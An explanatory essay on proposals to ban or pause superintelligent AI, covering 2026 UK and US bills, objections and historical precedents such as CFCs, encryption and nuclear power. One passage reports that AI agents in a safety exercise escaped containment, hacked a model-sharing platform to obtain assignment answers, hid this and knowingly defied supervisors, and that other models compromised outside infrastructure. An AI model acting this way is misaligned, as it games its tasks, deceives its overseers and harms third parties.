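# Banning a technology: precedents in history and fiction, and the case for restricting advanced AI

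## What would it mean to ban advanced AI?

A ban on advanced AI would be a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build AI systems above some level of capability, which goes further than regulating how people use existing systems. Most current proposals concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, which several leading AI companies have said they aim to build. Supporters of a ban fear that nobody could control such a system. Many of them consider it an existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. He defined it as a threat that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. That definition would include a future in which humanity survived but lost all say over what happened to it.

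Restrictions on a technology come in degrees. The mildest is a licence, which lets people build a technology once a regulator approves it, as with new medicines. A limit on use prohibits some applications but not the technology itself. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, outlaws certain kinds of social scoring but not the models that could do it. A moratorium halts development until a set date or until some condition is met, while a ban halts it with no planned end.

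In practice these steps overlap. A moratorium whose condition nobody can meet works as a ban, and so does a licence that the regulator never grants. A rule's effect also depends heavily on what it covers. A permanent ban on a machine that nobody can yet build may disrupt the industry less than a six-month halt to work on the systems it is training now.

### From relinquishment to the Statement on Superintelligence

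In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. It discussed the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and it treated machines more intelligent than people as part of robotics. Joy noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large industrial sites, while the newer technologies would require mainly knowledge and their products might copy themselves. A small group or a single accident could therefore do damage on a scale once possible only for states. He proposed that people give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous, which he called relinquishment, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He found hope in precedents such as the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons and the later treaties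 against biological and chemical arms.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, answered in essays and then at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He acknowledged the dangers but denied that a society could give up a whole field. He argued that dangerous capabilities grow out of thousands of small advances that people pursue for ordinary and useful ends, so there is no separate dangerous programme to close down. In his view, only something like a totalitarian government could stop all this work, and the attempt would deprive sick people of cures. Researchers who ignored the ban would continue in secret, while responsible ones would lose the knowledge they needed to build defences. He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as an agreement not to build nanomachines that can replicate on their own in the natural environment.

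Kurzweil's picture of many scattered projects still describes a good deal of software research, but it doesn't fit the training of the most capable AI models. That training takes enormous amounts of computing power, which few companies can afford. Today's proposals for a ban, including a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on that fact.

No government took up Joy's proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind current AI, to the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince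 Harry. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

The Statement's "prohibition" is a moratorium, since it has conditions for ending. These are demanding because they require both a scientific consensus on safety and public support. The Statement does not say who would judge whether a consensus exists or who would enforce the halt in the meantime, so legislators who wanted to act on it had to specify both.

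### The bills of September 2026

A run of incidents that summer involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, pushed legislators to act. In July, during a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, apparently because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the models with internet access.

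None of these systems was a superintelligence, and the Anthropic case looks more like human error than an escape. Supporters of a ban concluded that containment already fails with weaker systems. The British MP Alex Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, called the moment an early warning shot.

Sobel, who belongs to the Labour Party, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and described its purpose in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a domestic first step toward an international agreement. (Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, is also the author of an article of June 2026 in the magazine *Persuasion* that some aggregators credit to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.)

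The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by outcome and contains no measure of intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). This avoids arguments over what intelligence is and which test measures it. But an inspector can hardly observe a system's ability to defeat an army until it is too late, which is why much of the draft deals with "precursors" to superintelligence.

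Some precursors are resources, above all compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Government-designated suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, and all suppliers would have to report any suspicion that someone was using their compute for a forbidden project. Other precursors are skills of the AI system. The draft lists breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills. The draft also covers "accelerants", research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The only one it specifies is automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the work of building better AI. Intentional work on it would be a crime.

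These clauses would cover systems far less capable than superintelligence. Under the draft, a court would presume a substantial risk wherever a developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills, and a developer who had failed to give that risk due consideration would be guilty of recklessness. A company could therefore be prosecuted over a large enough gain in autonomous hacking well before it had a system able to challenge the state. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence for deliberate development. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would have to order that the models, code and hardware involved be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting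 its developer watch.

The bill has not become law and probably will not. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill, the journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day.

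In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a moratorium on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. During the moratorium, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard). The moratorium would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of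 AI* (Stan, 2026).

The threshold of 10^25 operations is not high by current standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold carries systemic risk, and outside estimates put GPT-4, a model from 2023, above it. The condition for ending the halt is also much less demanding than those in the 2025 Statement. The halt would end once an office is staffed and rules are in place, without requiring a finding that AI is safe, so its length would depend partly on the administration that does the hiring.

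The American bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. For the first definition, the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used "match or exceed", while the introduced bill requires AI to exceed human performance. The difference is large because systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks are much closer, if they don't already exist. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

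Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Both versions went to committee and were still there in early November. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won both chambers in November and one of the bill's original backers, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take and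 that incoming committee leaders were already lobbying to protect their jurisdictions.

### Objections, and the alternative of pacing

The British government told Sobel that a ban is not the right approach, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. It explained its reasoning more fully when it rejected a related proposal from members of the House of Lords, who wanted ministers to have emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to Sobel's bill, whose offences cover only work that people carry out or direct in the United Kingdom. They would apply to London-based Google DeepMind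 but not to its American and Chinese rivals. ControlAI responds that the bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a country that wants an international rule should bind itself first.

Burnham has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the problem. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20 group of large economies to conclude in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact: human control over AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. None of these bans anyone from building anything. Sobel's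 definition depends on what a system is capable of, so a system that could overpower the state but reliably obeyed its operators would satisfy Burnham's principle of human control and still break a law based on that definition. Whether someone should prefer the guardrails or the ban therefore depends partly on whether they think such obedience is achievable.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an alternative to a ban, which he calls pacing. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation. As IBTimes UK summarised them in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, they include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the speed of frontier development. Such rules would limit how fast developers advance, but not what they may eventually build. A government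 could tighten or loosen them as evidence came in, without giving up the medical and scientific benefits in the meantime. Sanders rejected this kind of compromise when he introduced his bill, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not ease off the accelerator, and that the heads of technology companies should not write their own rules. Pacing may be enough if the extra time lets safety research catch up, but otherwise it only postpones the same outcome.

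Other opponents of a ban do not accept that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as institutions can absorb it, that greater capability does not by itself bring greater power, and that people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. In their view, drastic restrictions guard against a speculative danger while concentrating the technology in few hands and making society less resilient. The break-ins of 2026 weaken the case for relying on ordinary containment, but they fell far short of extinction, and estimates of that risk still differ enormously.

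The Trump administration's opposition in September had other reasons behind it, mainly competition with China and dislike of international control. Trump told the United Nations that month that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted by Global News in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. People can hold that position regardless of how dangerous they think AI is.

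### Feasible or justified

These objections concern feasibility, meaning whether a ban would stop the technology, and justification, meaning whether stopping it would be right given what people would lose. The Cabinet Office's point about systems built elsewhere is about feasibility, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about justification. Kurzweil raised both in his reply to Joy, arguing that a ban would drive researchers underground and leave the sick without cures.

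A precedent can help show whether a ban is feasible or whether it is justified, but it rarely settles both questions. If a treaty once kept states from building some weapon, that is evidence that governments can hold back from a technology they could have pursued, at least under the conditions of that case. It doesn't show that they were right to do so, much less that AI deserves the same treatment. A restriction that failed may still have been well worth attempting. Fiction can help only with the question of justification. The ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* has lasted for thousands of years because Herbert wrote it that way, so the novel can at most give readers a reason to want or fear such a ban.

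Whether a ban on AI is feasible and whether it is desirable both depend partly on how it would be enforced. If a ban could hold only under the sort of government Kurzweil had in mind, one that watched every laboratory and data centre, it might be feasible, but that surveillance would be among the strongest arguments against it.

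## Have societies ever given up a technology they wanted?

Kurzweil's reply to Joy drew on the common belief that if a technology can be built, somebody will eventually build it. Bostrom put this more carefully as the technology completion conjecture, which Anders Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively stop.

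The conjecture has no deadline. One of Sandberg's examples is the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers didn't finish most of it until 1991, although the machine tools of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. A claim that allows for gaps of 170 years is hard to refute with historical evidence. It also barely weakens the case for a moratorium, which only has to delay a technology.

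Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a stronger version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody decides, and that a ban can only delay the result. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

Their main evidence is that inventions seldom depend on one person. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, currency and tax officials. These cases suggest that one inventor's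 refusal will rarely prevent a technology. They are much weaker evidence about whether bans work, because nobody had tried to stop Hall or Héroult.

Barnett and his co-founders discuss some restrictions that worked. They think countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many states built them. Human cloning has stayed off limits for a generation, but they point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that a ban will fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

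This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one they started with, but it is easy to apply after the fact. If a ban held, one can always say that the technology can't have been worth much. A fair test needs some idea of what people at the time thought they were giving up. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied to the founders that societies can at least choose which technologies to advance first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat prominent disputes about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements over the history of technology. But some of that history can be checked, and two projects have tried to collect the relevant cases.

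### Two collections of counterexamples

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, described the larger collection in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. He has estimated that it holds about 160 candidate cases, but warns that many need further analysis and that his ratings of each restraint's strength are subjective.

He sorts the cases by cause. Some technologies came late because nobody had thought of them. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Infighting among officials slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Early computing hardware and funding favoured other approaches to AI, which may have set back neural networks, the basis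 of today's systems, by decades.

In other cases, people considered a technology and then dropped it. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early attempt at something like the internet. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Most of the states that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes abandoned them.

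These causes matter more than the total. A weaver who never thought of the flying shuttle was not resisting it, and a committee that cancels a rival department's project may have no view about its dangers. Maas finds only a few cases in which the people responsible seem to have held back because of the risks, a treaty, public pressure or their country's standing. Those few are the closest precedents for a ban on AI. The sawmills are an odd but useful case because they suggest that legal uncertainty alone can keep investors away.

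AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, set a stricter rule for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The rule excludes projects that people dropped because they cost too much or didn't work, as well as acts of self-protection, such as a company canceling a product that would have bankrupted it.

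The group has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what each restraint cost:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power would save the countries that reject it $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
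- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the project's own publications sometimes differ on them. Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) gives only "many thousands" of lives for the Covid case.

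Korzekwa also identifies the main weakness of all three cases, which is that it's unclear who could have collected the money. Having a vaccine one or two months earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps not much to Pfizer or Moderna, since demand was not changing that quickly. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. So the actual incentive might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. People give up a gain more easily when most of it would go to others, and companies building AI expect to profit themselves.

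The three cases are more informative about how restraint works. Regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when they approve something that goes well, so they have a strong incentive to be cautious. Scientific communities can also close off a subject on their own. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. A restraint that depends on a small community's disapproval may not last once one prominent member breaks it.

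### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Neither collection shows how often restraint succeeds, partly because technologies nobody built leave few traces. A weapon proposal that a ministry rejected, for example, may survive only in a footnote or a classified file. Maas infers that people underestimate how common restraint has been. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, similarly argues that later generations see only the results of past decisions and wrongly assume that there was no other path.

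There is also a bias in the other direction. Many technologies failed for mundane reasons, and someone looking for restraint can mistake some of those failures for it. Around 1900, for example, electric cars were about as common in the United States as petrol cars. Maas's essay attributes their decline to culture, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries were heavy and held little energy, and they remained a serious handicap until lithium-ion cells improved in recent decades.

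The two explanations are hard to separate fully. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made short trips and needed no hand crank, and higher demand might have funded better batteries. Still, the technical explanation is stronger. The electric starter, which reached production cars in 1912, meant petrol cars no longer needed a crank either, so electric cars had little to offer buyers who wanted to drive far. Even if the cultural explanation is right, nobody gave up electric cars because they were dangerous, so they are a poor precedent for a ban.

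It is also unclear what giving up a technology means. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2011 that no technology has ever gone extinct, because somebody somewhere still makes it. In *Technically Lost*, Maas found a few exceptions, along with many techniques that people lost and later recovered. Written knowledge lasts better than the ability to use it. NASA kept the blueprints of the F-1 engine that launched the Moon missions, but when engineers returned to the design in 2013, they had to rework almost all of it because it had depended on custom parts and the experience of the people who built it. American weapons laboratories forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads, within a few years after the late 1980s. So a long halt can set a technology back even when nobody destroys any knowledge, although a determined government can usually recover the technology.

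The largest problem is that nobody has counted how many dangerous and tempting technologies people have seriously considered, and nobody has a good rule for what counts as one technology. Suppose that all 160 of Maas's cases were genuine. If people had considered 200 such technologies, they would have shown restraint 80 per cent of the time. If they had considered 20,000, they would have done so less than 1 per cent of the time.

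One sound example is still enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens. The cases can also show why a restriction held or failed, and for that a few well-documented cases are more useful than a long list.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

As an example of a government holding back a technology, Maas cites a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Japanese craftsmen improved on the European matchlock, and guns had prevailed over swords by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years. A Nippon Foundation page quotes Perrin offering this as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. In an early review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) enjoyed the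 story but doubted its lessons, and could not see how it proved Perrin's claim that a society can prosper without economic growth.

Historians of Japan have since rejected much of the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together their findings, which come largely from domain and village records. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. Japan as a whole may have had 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation. Peasants used them mainly to hunt and to drive boar and deer away from their crops.

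Japan's "sword hunt" of 1588, before Tokugawa rule, ordered peasants to hand over firearms along with other weapons, but in practice officials concentrated on swords, because wearing a pair of them marked a man as a warrior. The Tokugawa government later licensed gunsmiths and controlled their orders, and production fell steeply after the 1660s.

The authorities' most effective restriction was on shooting at people. A 1610 ordinance threatened to annihilate any village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also came to an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, so villagers who took guns to a protest used them to signal. Villages also checked who could use guns. One refused to renew a man's permission because the other villagers thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted.

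These limits held fairly well for about two centuries. They weakened in the nineteenth century, when landless outlaws acquired guns illegally and villages armed themselves in response. For most of that time the restrictions did Japan little harm, because it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. That changed in the 1850s, when Western warships arrived and the country had to modernise its weapons quickly.

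The blogger lupusyonderboy partly defends Perrin in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, arguing that historians have moved too quickly from showing that Perrin got the causes wrong to denying that Japan abandoned guns at all. The complaint is reasonable, since gunmaking did shrink and armies did stop fighting with guns. But for anyone seeking a precedent, the cause is what matters. The historian Peter Lorge, whom lupusyonderboy quotes in a later instalment, wrote that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. That would mean Japan's warriors gave up something they no longer needed, and farmers, who still needed guns, did keep them.

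### Chlorofluorocarbons

People clearly wanted chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded foam and cleaned electronics, and they were neither flammable nor very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from that light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

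Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required industrial countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010, with exemptions for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Every UN member state has ratified the treaty. The ban is permanent, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

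CFCs had substitutes, which is the usual explanation for this success, but not all of them were ready when governments acted. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The prospect of a ban made substitutes worth developing, and a company that had them ready could expect to gain from a rule that closed the old market. Barnett and his co-founders treat the availability of substitutes as a fixed fact about a technology, but in this case it depended partly on policy.

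Substitutes also kept the cost down and let consumers keep their refrigerators while giving up only one family of chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States roughly $20 billion and bring trillions of dollars in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer.

The treaty's design also helped. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. There was still some cheating. Instruments that sample the air far from any factory detected an unexpected rise after 2012 in emissions of one of the main CFCs, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the findings became public. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016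 governments amended the treaty to phase those down too.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government classed it as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s the government worried that criminals and hostile states would use strong encryption to hide their communications. It generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of combinations, so trying every 128-bit key was not feasible.

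In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies spread abroad over the internet despite the export restriction. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the investigation without charging him, so this best-known case doesn't fit the claim by Barnett and his co-founders that the government prosecuted developers. Zimmermann's supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone wanted it.

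Sandberg attributes the failure to the portability of computer code and the growth of online trade. Both made the rules harder to enforce, and the growth of trade also made them more expensive to keep. Shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online, and American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to competitors in countries without such limits. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government's licensing system violated a programmer's freedom of speech. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

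For years the controls did leave many people outside the United States using browsers with weak encryption, because that was the version American companies could give them. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. The controls therefore made ordinary users less safe, in America as well as abroad, without keeping strong encryption away from determined users.

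### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best evidence that a rich country can turn down something valuable for decades. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's report for AI Impacts, found great differences between countries. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to return to nuclear power. Germany's government responded to Fukushima by ordering a phase-out, and its last reactors closed in April 2023.

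The United States never banned nuclear power. In the early 1960s local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations, but they could not defeat the industry in national politics. Instead, the federal regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s. The only reactors begun after 1978 that the country has completed are two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024.

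The rising costs then became self-reinforcing. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and early reactors followed that pattern. Once orders stopped, manufacturers stopped learning, and reactors stayed expensive partly because nobody was building them.

Heninger estimates the loss by asking what American reactors might have cost under different rules. He starts with a price of $150 per megawatt-hour, about 80 per cent of which, or $120, is construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At Korean prices, construction would fall to $30 and the total to $60, which is near the price of gas and probably below that of coal. He then supposes that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, had moved from coal to nuclear power. A saving of $20 per megawatt-hour would have come to $16 billion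 a year.

The lives lost matter more. Heninger uses estimates from the website Our World in Data, which attribute about 25 deaths to each terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours) of electricity from coal, mainly through air pollution. The estimate is about 3 deaths for gas and about 0.03 for nuclear power, including accidents. Replacing 800 terawatt-hours of coal power a year with nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year, while replacing the same amount of gas power would prevent about 2,000.

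Those results differ tenfold depending on what the reactors are assumed to have replaced. By 2022 coal produced only about a fifth of American electricity, so the higher number rests on the assumption that nuclear power would have eliminated coal. Regulation was also not the only reason construction stopped. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made slow projects ruinously expensive. Heninger does not claim to know whether the regulator intended its rules to hold back nuclear power or whether they did so unintentionally because of bad incentives.

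The German figures are more reliable because the government closed working plants on a known schedule. Heninger cites a study by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha of the closure of about half of Germany's reactors. They found that each year the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths from air pollution, raised operating costs by $1.6 billion and did $1.8 billion of climate damage, but saved Germany about $0.2 billion by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

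If these estimates are even roughly right, the restriction was feasible and also a mistake. It lasted because the people it harmed mostly didn't know it was harming them. No one can identify which Germans died from the extra coal smoke, whereas everyone saw the explosions at Fukushima, where the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation. Coal and gas are therefore good substitutes for nuclear power for a household paying its electricity bill, but less so for a person with bad lungs living near a power station.

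### What the lasting restrictions had in common

Drawing on a wider set of cases, Sandberg suggests that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can both decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, and when many parties are involved. These are impressions from selected examples and have not been tested statistically, but they fit the four cases above fairly well.

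Encryption was hard to restrict because anyone with a computer could copy the software, online business depended on it, and American law did not bind programmers elsewhere. Other technologies were easier to control. CFCs came from a limited number of chemical plants, nobody can hide a nuclear power station for long, and Japan's gunsmiths worked mostly in a few towns where officials could supervise them. When a government cannot control a technology directly, it can sometimes restrict a service that the technology depends on. As Sandberg notes, the United States limited online gambling in 2006 by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments.

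Demand is less fixed than the list suggests. Peace reduced demand for guns in Japan, and the Montreal Protocol helped create the products that replaced CFCs. In both cases, most people did not have to give up anything they badly needed. Nuclear power is the partial exception, but the losses from giving it up were spread so thinly that there was little organised opposition.

Where restrictions lasted, the countries that accepted them also had little to fear from those that didn't. French reactors posed no military threat to Germany, and a country that kept making CFCs would have gained cheap refrigerants at most, while losing access to its trading partners. Tokugawa Japan faced no immediate foreign threat for two centuries, and it rearmed when one arrived.

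None of these restrictions stopped all cheating, but they did not need to, because the harm grew roughly in proportion to the amount of cheating. Illegal CFC production delays the recovery of the ozone layer by a few years, and a hidden musket in a Japanese village threatened the neighbours but not the state. A restriction that stopped most cheating therefore achieved most of its purpose. A ban on superintelligence might have to prevent every violation, if a single system could cause the harm that the ban was meant to prevent.

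## What did treaties against weapons achieve?

Weapons are harder to give up than refrigerants or power stations, because a country that gives up a weapon may lose a war to a neighbour that kept it. Even so, nearly every government has joined treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The treaties ban different things and have very different ways of checking compliance, and members have cheated on all three.

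### An international owner for atomic energy

The most radical proposal came when only the United States had the bomb. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee consulted a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report as the most detailed American plan of the period.

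Oppenheimer's group thought that inspections alone would fail. A country that could lawfully mine and enrich uranium would always be close to a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what it intended. The report therefore proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium from the mine onwards and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and do research, using fuel from the Authority. This would have made violations much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant in national hands would break the rules, whatever its owner claimed to use it for.

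The Authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would have handed over its materials, its plants and finally its bombs, in stages. The group wrongly assumed that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to just present other people's ideas and rewrote important parts. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. In his version, private companies would do the mining and refining. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, which might include atomic attack.

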